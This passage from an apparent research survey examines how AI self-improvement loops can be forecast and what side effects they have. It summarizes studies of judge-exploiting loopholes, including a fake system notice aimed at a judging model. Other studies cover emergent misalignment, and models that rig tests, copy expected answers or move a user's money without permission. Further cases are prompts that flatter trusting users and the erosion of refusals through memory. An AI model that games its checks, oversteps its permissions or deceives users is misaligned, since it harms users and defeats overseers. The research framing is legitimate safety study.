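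Their test questions came from the same collection as the training questions. Accuracy on a separate maths competition tended to rise as well, but they did not try to forecast it. They left training on conversations and agent tasks to future work, though most of the systems in this report perform such tasks.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises a further difficulty, which is that most training runs end long before the plateau. On the rising part of the curve, a simpler formula fits too:

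R = R₀ + B_lin log(C / C_ref)

C_ref is a reference amount of computing and B_lin is the slope. The formula has no ceiling, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it must eventually fail. In the paper's experiments, both formulas matched the data almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to twice the computing in maths, but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

A forecaster therefore can't tell from a good fit how far a forecast will hold. Suppose a run has reached the midpoint of an S-shaped curve with B = 1.7, and the forecaster extends a straight line from there at the same slope. With twice the compute, the curve gives 76% of the total gain and the line gives 79%. With eight times the compute, the curve gives 97% and the line gives 138%.

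### Which loophole the model will find

Even a perfect forecast of a model's score would not show how the model reached it. If a language model judges the answers, scores can rise because the trained model has found something that the judge wrongly accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first.

Some judging models mark a lone "{" as a correct answer to a maths problem, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A list of such flaws doesn't show which one training will reinforce, because the model must first produce the flawed answer and the judge must then accept it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

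exposure = answers per training step × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

The result is the number of rewards the pattern is expected to earn per step at the start of training. The researchers measured both rates beforehand by sampling 4,000 answers from the starting model and showing the judge each pattern on 471 problems. Each training step used 256 answers, eight for each of 32 problems.

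The table shows two runs with the same judge, in which the researchers had made two patterns unusually common.

| Run | Pattern | Model produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| 1 | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| 2 | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
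| 2 | Fake system notice telling the judge to accept | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

In the first run, the judge was more likely to accept the claim about theorems, but the model exploited the claim about algorithms first. In the second run, the model produced the fake notice more often but exploited the claim about theorems first. Exposure correctly predicted which one the model would exploit first in both runs, and in the other four runs of this kind.

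The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges and 14 patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. At least one pattern met this threshold in 12 runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest production rate in only 2.

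Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. The predicted step is about 280 divided by the exposure, so exploitation of a pattern that earns twice as many rewards should begin in half as many steps. For the first run in the table, the formula predicted step 82, with a range from 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the central prediction.

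A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model exploited another judge, with 93.3% accuracy, in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

Exploitation occurred only on problems that the starting model usually got wrong. GRPO gives a success more weight when it is rare in its group, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as much effect on hard problems as on easy ones.

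To simulate a repair, the researchers repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. In three of them, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited next. Blocking the pattern exploited in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because another pattern took its place. An audit that covers all the known flaws is therefore more useful than one that finds only the worst.

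### How far the loophole forecast reaches

The evidence comes from one small model, with 1.5 billion weights, trained for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. A larger model might learn a trick that isn't among the 14 patterns, and researchers can't calculate exposure for a pattern they haven't listed.

The researchers also had to plant the flaws. The original model produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, far too rarely for training to pick them up in 300 steps. So before the main experiment they fine-tuned the model on examples, about a quarter of which were flawed (3–3.8% in the two-pattern runs). This let them vary production rates independently of acceptance rates, which makes the causal claim more convincing. But the experiment doesn't show how well an audit would predict flaws that arise naturally, because their starting rates may be too low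 to measure with 4,000 samples.

Exposure predicts only the first loophole, which is its most important limit for forecasting how the trained model will end up. In six runs, the model later began exploiting another pattern as well. In one of the two-pattern runs, it began exploiting "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 170, and by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced "{". At the start, "Thought process:" had an exposure of only 1.24, compared with 4.55 for "{".

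Lyu and colleagues explain this by the way GRPO compares answers within a group. At first, most answers fail, so any trick the judge accepts scores above average. Once "{" fills most of each group, the average is roughly the rate at which the judge accepts "{", and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can gain on it. The judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and "{" on 69%. How often the model produces each pattern has a large effect on which one spreads early, while acceptance rates matter more later, provided the model still produces the better-accepted pattern.

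### Why a scaffold search is harder to forecast

The 100,000-hour training run made about 7,400 tiny updates, so its accuracy could follow a smooth curve. A scaffold loop makes far fewer changes, and each can have a large effect or none. Khatri and colleagues had about 75 measurements to fit from their largest run. The loops in Xu's experiment ran for five rounds, which gives very few points for fitting a curve with three unknowns, even if the scores did follow one.

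There is also no obvious scale for ordering the possible edits. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning a system prompt from overall scores as a search through discrete texts of varying length, with only a limited number of tests. It uses Bayesian optimization, which estimates from the results so far how well untested options will do. Such estimates depend on knowing which options are alike. Similar wording is an unreliable guide to that, because adding "of delivery" to the returns prompt changes the answers, while rephrasing the whole prompt might change nothing.

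A single edit can also give the agent a new strategy. In Xu's experiment, a mechanism that shortened long outputs rescued 57 tasks on a search benchmark where the agent's runs had been crashing. No one could have predicted a jump that large from the earlier scores. An engineer might have predicted it from the error messages, but only by diagnosing the fault, which is the proposer's job.

Forecasting is harder still because the proposer is a model, so predicting the loop's result requires predicting what the proposer will identify in the failures and what it will write. One could adapt the idea of exposure by sampling many proposed edits and measuring how often the evaluator accepts each type. But the proposer's inputs, the scaffold and its failures, change every round, so the acceptance rates from the first round could soon be out of date.

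*What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) found that changing the evidence given to the model that rewrites the prompt can change the kind of prompt it writes. On multiple-choice science questions, a balanced mix of evidence led to a short prompt about identifying the key principles and explaining the chosen answer. Evidence without examples led to a prompt that told the model to reject common sense and fact retrieval and to derive every answer from fundamental laws. Part of the difference may be chance, since two searches with the same evidence might also produce different prompts.

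The starting prompt can matter even more. GEPA raised average scores in the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, but it can make a bad starting prompt worse. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for the maths benchmark GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their own method reached 87.57% from the same prompt. It separates guessing the cause of a failure from rewriting the prompt, tests several guesses in parallel and sometimes restarts from a random point.

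GSM8K is a familiar benchmark, and other prompts had already scored far higher on it, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected a large gain. The fall is also surprising because GEPA keeps the starting prompt in its pool and returns whichever candidate scores highest on the scoring set. If Liu and colleagues used that rule, the worse prompt must have scored at least as well as the starting prompt on that set, so even the last score before the final test was a poor predictor of the result.

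Repeated searches from a sound starting point may vary less. The average scores of Xu's three searches differed about as little as the results of Khatri and colleagues' three repeated training runs, although the searches' scores on individual benchmarks did not agree. One search might therefore roughly predict a second search's average score, but not which tasks would improve. Three repeats are too few to show how often a search fails badly.

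### Predicting performance from the design

Another approach is to predict an agent's performance from a description of its scaffold. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents. The five arrangements were a single agent, several agents working separately, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents debating as equals, and agents that reported to a coordinator but also talked directly with each other.

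The best arrangement depended heavily on the task. A single agent scored 34.9% on average on financial analysis, while a coordinated group of agents scored 63.1%. On a planning task set in Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8% and a group of agents working separately scored 17.0%. The financial work split naturally into parts, such as regulatory news and company filings, while each step of the planning task depended on the one before.

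Kim and colleagues fitted a formula with 20 parameters to these results. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the score of a single agent, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages per turn. On combinations left out of the fit, the formula explained about 37% of the variation in scores. A version with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%. The other 16 parameters therefore added about one percentage point, a very small gain, though Kim and colleagues call it substantial. On the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters, the full formula ranked worst of the four versions compared.

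The formula was much better at choosing an arrangement. It picked the best of the five for 87% of the left-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule based only on the model's ability. These combinations came from benchmarks that were also in the fitted data. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, actual scores were hard to predict.

Their simplest rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It held for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark in two later tests. One exception is a set of office tasks on which single agents averaged 62.9% but agents that debated as equals reached 66.4%. The two later tests used only 20 tasks each, so individual scores were uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

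Forecasting the result of an improvement loop is harder than choosing among five arrangements. GEPA's corrected returns prompt runs with the same model, tools and number of agents as the original, and the formula has no input for what the instructions mean. It would therefore give both prompts the same score unless someone first ran the agent with each one and entered the results.

Some predictors use more of the scaffold as input. *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (2025) estimates how well a workflow of several model calls will perform, without running it, by using graph neural networks, which process diagrams of connected parts. *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (2025) adds the workflow's code and prompts to the predictor's input. After training on a small set of workflows with known results, the predictor guides the search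 towards promising workflows. *GLOW* (2025) predicts whether a workflow will solve a particular task.

A few real tests can improve such estimates. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026) compared several low-compute estimates with full tests of every workflow in one automated search. The best estimate combined a model's prediction with the results of a few test runs. It tracked the full scores more closely than the prediction alone and had a smaller average error than the few runs alone.

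All of these methods estimate the score of a candidate that already exists. They can reduce the computation a search needs by ruling out weak designs, but they don't predict what the proposer will write next. The result of a whole search depends on both the candidates' scores and what the proposer writes.

### How much of the best score is luck

One part of a search's result can be calculated before it starts, namely how far chance will inflate the winning score. Suppose a loop tries 20 edits, none of which makes any difference. Every version of the agent has a 60% chance of passing each of 50 test tasks. The standard deviation of one version's score is

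√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.87 × 6.9 is about 13. The best version will therefore appear to pass about 73% of tasks, a gain of 13 points, although all 20 are equally good.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates and tasks.

| Test tasks | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
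|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 points | 13 points | 17 points |
| 200 | 4 points | 6 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |

The inflation is smaller if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, since those results don't vary. It is also smaller if one candidate really is much better than the rest. A longer search or a smaller test set makes it larger. This inflation is one reason gains can vanish on new tasks. Testing the chosen candidate on tasks that played no part in the selection gives an unbiased estimate.

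The same arithmetic helps explain why the training curves look so smooth. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 answers per measurement, 16 for each of 1,000 problems. For a fixed set of problems, chance variation in the answers then gives the score a standard deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points. Measuring a single candidate in a scaffold loop this precisely would take more than twice as many rollouts as the longest GEPA search on Qwen3 8B used in total.

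## Side effects outside the optimised task

A self-improvement loop can reach its forecast score and still change behaviour that nobody scored, whether it updates weights or edits a prompt. Updated weights can affect any answer the model gives. An edited prompt affects only the agent that uses it, but that agent may do many things besides the task the loop measured. For example, a refund agent may also handle complaints and card details, and a prompt edit that raises its refund score could change how it handles either.

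### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The best-known side effect of changing a model's weights is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's summary of their 2026 paper in *Nature*, the original model rarely wrote such code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humanity, and other answers contained harmful or violent advice. Nature Asia also reports the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from another company.

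*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original test had only eight questions, so the 20% does not measure the rate in ordinary conversation.

The effect seems to have surprised researchers. Li and colleagues write that Betley's group discovered it by accident. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey, although an unsigned blog post is weak evidence. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll calls the misalignment surprisingly broad in some cases.

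An effect that surprised people may still be forecastable by someone who knows what to measure. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, and prompts that it treats alike tend to give similar lists. Li and colleagues recorded these lists before any harmful training. They averaged the lists for a harmful training set and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average:

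distance = 1 − cos(a, b)

Here, a is the list for the test prompt, b is the average list for the training set, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, so two lists that point the same way have a distance of zero. They then fine-tuned the model on the harmful set, and GPT-5.4 rated how evil its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and rating averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that the ratings always fell as distance grew. For the same models without the harmful training, it was −0.07.

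The forecast is rougher than the correlation suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result for each model's best layer, and both choices tend to strengthen a correlation. The distance also only ranks the prompts and can't be used to estimate how many bad answers to expect, though it could help a developer decide which untested behaviour to check first.

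The form of the training examples mattered as well as their content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short programs that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversations that recommend it. For the same content, examples in code format produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than examples in advice format. The standard test questions are closer in form to requests for advice than to code, so this fits the idea that the damage is greatest on inputs that resemble the training data.

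Prompts that gave the original models a bad character also made them misbehave. Distance from the harmful training data made no difference to how evil these answers were. The weight update therefore had a more local effect than the prompts, which is the opposite of what the usual view predicts. This is because the training examples were all about one topic, while an instruction to be evil doesn't specify any.

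### When training rewards cheating

Betley and colleagues chose harmful examples on purpose, but a self-improvement loop would acquire them only by mistake, most likely by rewarding answers that exploit a flaw in the evaluator. Lyu and colleagues use a measure called exposure to forecast which flaw a model will exploit first, but exposure doesn't indicate what else the model learns from exploiting it.

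Two studies of this question reached very different results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, summarizes the earlier one, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents describing the available hacks, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to hack, and misalignment then appeared on every evaluation they ran. The model pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work.

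Preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting each reduced the spread. Inoculation prompting changes only the prompt used during training, so that the hack is permitted rather than an apparent breach of the rules. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission has less reason to learn that it is the kind of system that disobeys. If that explanation is right, the side effects of a weight update depend partly on the wording of the training prompts, and a loop that edits those prompts could increase or reduce the side effects without anyone intending it.

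Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning alone to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a large and varied set of coding tasks with exploitable tests. They didn't tell the models beforehand that any hacks existed, but both learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and in some runs it replaced the program that executed the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

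The trained models also cheated more than the untrained ones on several tests they had never seen, including one in which a model can cheat against a chess program. In another, the model did the long calculations before the timer started, although the researchers had expected it to claim more processors than it was allowed. However, the models often tried one trick and stopped, and they cheated much less outside programming.

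The models showed almost no broader misalignment. Misalignment rates were around 1% on the questions from Betley and colleagues, and scores on Anthropic's six behavioural tests were close to zero. The exception was a test of whether a model disables monitoring, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment with the reverse of inoculation, a prompt that called hacking unsafe and unacceptable. The reward dropped for a while, then recovered as the models went back to hacking, but the misalignment scores didn't change.

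Both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on harmful examples, as Betley's group had done, so the difference isn't simply that these models are immune. The synthetic documents may have mattered, perhaps by teaching the model to treat reward hacking as a single bad trait. But Anthropic also saw misalignment spread when it described the hacks only in the prompt. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that the training may have been too short or too weak. The UK's AI Security Institute got intermediate results in a reproduction with open models. The models hacked reliably but became misaligned in only some runs, at rates of about 4–12% at most.

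The broad effect may also be less common than published results suggest. A commenter on the post claims that several unpublished attempts to produce it through reinforcement learning failed. A developer who knows that a run will reward cheating can therefore expect more cheating on similar tasks, but can't yet tell whether anything worse will follow.

### Bad examples in a prompt

Models also pick up patterns from examples in their input, so narrow examples can have broad effects without any training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when this leads to misbehaviour on other subjects. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, in two forms. In one, the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, followed by a new question. In the other, the same words appeared as excerpts from documents.

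The model then answered 64 questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers. Presenting the advice as earlier answers instead of documents raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. On the 35 questions that don't touch on money or danger, the rates for finance were 28.6% with earlier answers and 1.1% with documents, and the rates for sports were 31.4% and 1.4%. When a person who felt isolated after moving abroad asked for advice, the model recommended cutting off their existing friends to force themselves to adapt.

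Misaligned answers appeared only when the input contained harmful advice and presented it as behaviour to continue. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to keep to the style and attitude of the text, the rate of misaligned answers with documents rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same instruction with harmless text of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

Many scaffolds put example answers into a model's context. A DSPy compiler adds worked examples to the prompt, and an agent with a memory reloads records of its own earlier answers. If a loop stored eight reckless financial answers because customers had rated them highly, those answers could affect how the agent talks about loneliness, and an evaluator that tests only financial questions wouldn't detect the change.

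How serious this is depends on the model. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, which depended on where the text appeared to come from. With an instruction to continue, the financial advice led to misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when it appeared as Grok's own earlier replies, but less than 2% when it appeared as tool output. The advice affected Gemini in both cases. Stored examples that are harmless with one model could therefore cause problems after a switch to another.

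A single system prompt can also suppress the effect. Under two attacks that told Gemini to follow the harmful text, it gave misaligned answers 40.0% to 56.2% of the time. After the researchers added a system prompt that marked the text as untrusted evidence, Gemini gave no misaligned answers in 105 attempts for any combination of attack and topic. They didn't test attacks designed to get around that prompt, so it isn't a general defence.

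### Scaffold searches that game their score

People chose the bad examples in those experiments, but a scaffold search can also find ways to cheat by itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several cases from months of running prompt optimizers, mostly on agents that review contracts. One of these agents has to decide whether each clause breaks company policy and explain why. A judging model then compares the explanation with a human reviewer's.

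The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain keywords, so the optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without any improvement in the work, and the agent's precision in finding bad clauses didn't change. These results come from single runs on small test sets. The sets on which Wahi's judge graded explanations had fewer than 20 cases each, and no single number of cases below 20 can yield both percentages. The two rates therefore probably cover different cases, and the size of the increase is uncertain.

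That rewrite made the explanations harder to read but did not change the decisions. Another did more harm by removing tax rules from the prompt. A bug in the software that imported human reviews had marked some bad clauses as acceptable, along with an agreement that lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly flagged the omission, the evaluator counted this as an error, and the optimizer removed the rules in response. The agent's score went up, but it would then have missed the same fault in any contract.

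In a third loop, which tuned a judge of code quality, the optimizer replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. These 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the loop accepted the placeholder as an improvement.

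Adding tools to a scaffold gives the agent more ways to cheat. In early tests, Wahi's agents could browse the folder where the software stored old results, and they copied the expected answers from it. With file access, an agent passed all 47 cases in one set, while the same agent passed 68.1% without it. Wahi noticed the cheating because one of the 47 cases was faulty and no honest agent could have passed it. Wahi now includes such impossible cases on purpose. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine also raised its score by interfering with a check instead of correcting the fault that the check was meant to detect.

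An agent can drift in this way even if no optimizer edits its prompt. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls this in-context reward hacking. Suppose an agent's task is to get as much engagement as possible on Twitter, and it bases each new post on its most popular earlier ones. In Pan's experiments with GPT-4, the posts became more engaging over successive rounds but also more toxic. Telling the model to avoid toxic posts didn't prevent this, and among the Claude 3 models the larger ones did worse.

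Obstacles can have a similar effect. In one of Pan's examples, a banking agent tries to pay an invoice, gets an error because the account doesn't have enough money, and then transfers money from the user's other accounts without permission. In tests with simulated tools, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took more unsafe actions the more errors they tried to get around.

In the notation of Ren and colleagues, these agents can drift without changing their weights or scaffold, because the feedback can remain in the temporary state of a run. If the scaffold saves the popular posts and reloads them the next day, the drift becomes part of the memory.

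### Weights, memory, tools and workflow in one study

Those cases come from separate groups with different aims. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined weight and scaffold changes together, looking for harm that arises while an agent improves itself without deliberately harmful training data.

In one study of self-improvement through weights, all the models that set themselves coding problems and trained on the solutions became less safe, even though the problems and solutions contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated one method for 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. A separate agent, which learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions after training and began to click on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

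Notes that an agent keeps in memory can have side effects well outside the task they came from. An agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies drawn from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share for which it successfully produced what was asked rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Part of the effect may come from having a lot of text about coding in the input, regardless of the lessons in that text.

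The workflow experiment began with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. A search program then spent 20 rounds rearranging the calls to improve the score on ordinary programming problems. The final arrangement generates three solutions and then combines them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing in the new arrangement looks dangerous.

The final step tended to favour detailed answers. In one case, it preferred a program that really contacted an attacker's server to one that only printed a message. A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of requests and the final step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did:

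0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so the match may be partly coincidental. Still, best-of-n selection can weaken a safeguard as easily as it can improve a score.

The tool experiments measured how often agents failed, but not how much worse they had become. In each of 25 pairs of tasks, agents wrote a tool for a harmless job and then faced a similar job with a security risk. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. When Shao and colleagues offered agents popular software projects with hidden malicious code, the model that refused most often did so only 7.28% of the time.

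Memory also caused the most sudden change. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. Within the next ten, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed. Shao and colleagues tested it on only ten requests at a time, so the exact shape of the fall is uncertain, but the event that triggered it is clear from the logs.

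In a larger test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves, so that the actions with the best past ratings were wrong for the new case. One medical agent's memories showed good ratings for reassuring people, and it told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models chose the previously successful action in more than 60% of the cases, and never did anything unsafe without the memories. The cases were designed to elicit this mistake, so the rate doesn't show how often it happens in normal use.

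Shao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training, told the agent with a memory to treat its notes as references, not rules, and added an instruction to the workflow's final step to pay attention to safety.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
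| Memory | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The rows use different models and tests, so comparing them can't establish which kind of change is most dangerous. None of the repairs restored the original level of safety. Scaffold changes can also affect behaviour outside their intended task, since refusals dropped even though neither the notes nor the workflow had anything to do with harmful requests.

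### Finding loopholes with and without training

A fairer comparison gives training and prompt search the same budget and goal. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, using SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. In 32 of them, the rules come from real regulations with loopholes that the authorities later closed. The researchers removed the amendments that closed the loopholes and told the model how outcomes would be scored, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found one, the system added a rule against it and the search continued.

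The side effect here is that the model undermines the purpose of the rules. In a simulation of airline tickets, for example, the model, which earned points for cheap travel, recommended buying a ticket to a more distant city, getting off at the stopover and carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final destination.

The table gives the share of known loopholes that each method found. The trained model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the other methods used it with frozen weights.

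| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | The same rules in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many samples, no feedback | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Prompt evolution | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On real regulations, reinforcement learning found 61.25% of the loopholes and prompt evolution found 53.44%. Of the trained model's strategies, 90.85% matched a known loophole, compared with 78.73% for prompt evolution. But drawing many samples from the frozen model did as well as prompt evolution, so the model could already find most of what training found. On the other two sets, where each system has one planted loophole, prompt evolution matched or beat training.

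The same paper reports a much larger, 25-fold gap, but this compares only the highest scores in a single simulation, about engagement on social media. Repeated prompting reached 720 there, which implies a score of around 18,000 for reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out prompt evolution, and scores depend heavily on how each simulation awards points. In five longer training runs, the best scores ranged from 328 for credit cards to 72,000 for government purchasing. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much more dangerous training is in general.

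The percentages also have limits because a language model judged whether each strategy matched a known loophole, and a vague strategy can match several. The airline plan alone matched nine of ten. The model agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, which is good, but its errors could still affect a gap of under 8 points.

Training had an effect that is harder to get from a prompt written for one set of rules. Models trained only on the real regulations did better on the invented and fictional rules than models trained directly on those. Liu and colleagues tested several stages of the training run, and the best one beat direct training by more than 15 points on both. Choosing the best stage makes the method look better than it is, but the skill of finding loopholes evidently carried over to rules the model had never seen.

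The models' built-in safeguards gave little protection at either level. Models often refused when asked outright for loopholes, but they almost never refused when the prompt asked for a high score, whether their weights were frozen or being trained.

### Scope, persistence and reversal

A weight update can affect any task and any software that uses the updated model, though its effect is often weaker further from the training data. A scaffold edit can't affect a system that doesn't load it, so an engineer can limit its reach by keeping a coding agent's notes away from an agent that talks to customers. Within one agent, there is no such boundary between tasks. The notes about bugs affected responses to requests for malware, and the financial advice in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* affected answers about moving abroad. If a company shares one memory among all its agents, a bad note can reach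 almost as far as a weight update.

Side effects in the weights last through every new conversation until someone retrains or replaces the model. Those in a prompt or memory last as long as the scaffold keeps loading the text, which may be one run or several years. Training can also move side effects from the scaffold into the weights. Tiwari and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can build into the weights what a prompt once supplied, and the same could happen with a bad habit. For example, a faulty memory might lead an agent to give away refunds in conversations that are rated highly. If a loop trains on those conversations, deleting the memory afterwards won't remove what the model learned from them.

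Before that happens, removing the text fully corrects the agent's future behaviour. Restoring a saved copy of the weights does too, but it also discards every later update. Shao and colleagues tried to counteract the harmful change without removing it, and their repairs fell short for weights, memory and workflow.

Either kind of removal requires someone to notice the problem and trace it to its source. Wahi's optimizer raised its score by deleting the tax rules, so the loop gave no reason to restore them. The import bug had marked clauses as acceptable even where the reviewer's comment described them as violations. Rollback at either level does not undo what the agent did in the meantime, such as approving a contract or paying a refund.

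## The argument that readable changes make scaffold improvement safer

A harmful edit to a scaffold at least leaves text or code that someone can read. For this reason, some researchers want AI systems to get as much of their ability as possible from the scaffold rather than from training. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano (2023) says he thinks a system that relies on a larger model is less safe than an equally capable one that uses a smaller model inside a scaffold that splits each task into steps people understand.

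People can check such a system's steps one at a time and change any they dislike. The model can also be weaker, which matters to Christiano because he thinks training a simpler model is less likely to produce deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other aim.

Supporters of this view also argue that people can read and rewrite an agent's goals if the scaffold gives the model a written goal and passes on written sub-goals. When training selects an agent for getting results, its goals may exist only in the weights. Combining the two approaches is risky because a trained model might write plans that hide its goals.

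Christiano had in mind scaffolds that people write. He noted that agents built this way don't need the kind of measurable goal that leads to reward hacking. But a self-improvement loop needs such a goal, the evaluator's score, and Wahi's optimizers gamed their scores while the models stayed frozen. The benefit of using a weaker model also disappears if a loop builds its scaffold around the strongest model available.

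The argument therefore applies to self-improvement only if the loop leaves its gains in a form people can read, people can tell from them how the system will behave, and the gains stay in the scaffold instead of moving into the weights.

### Prompts that describe the cheat

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, tested whether a prompt optimizer that learns a way to cheat describes it in the prompts it writes. They built three environments with faulty rewards and ran both GEPA and reinforcement learning in them.

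| Environment | Task | What the faulty reward encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint that points to a wrong answer | Following the hint |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Replies to users who ask about false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with sceptics |
| Word Chain | Chains such as rock, roll, dice, in which neighbours form a phrase, followed by a self-critique | Leaving flaws out of the critique, which the judging model reads |

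The researchers compared systems that cheated at similar rates. They checked whether the prompts optimized by GEPA described the cheat and whether the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in their written reasoning. In all three environments, prompts that caused frequent cheating described the cheat in "a significant majority of cases", while the trained models mentioned it less consistently.

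One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy explicitly tells the model to search its notes about the user for signs of scepticism, such as consulting a doctor or checking facts. The model should debunk a sceptical user's suspicions, but tell a trusting user that their suspicions are true and cite hidden technology as support. The trained models only sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's claims, and they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

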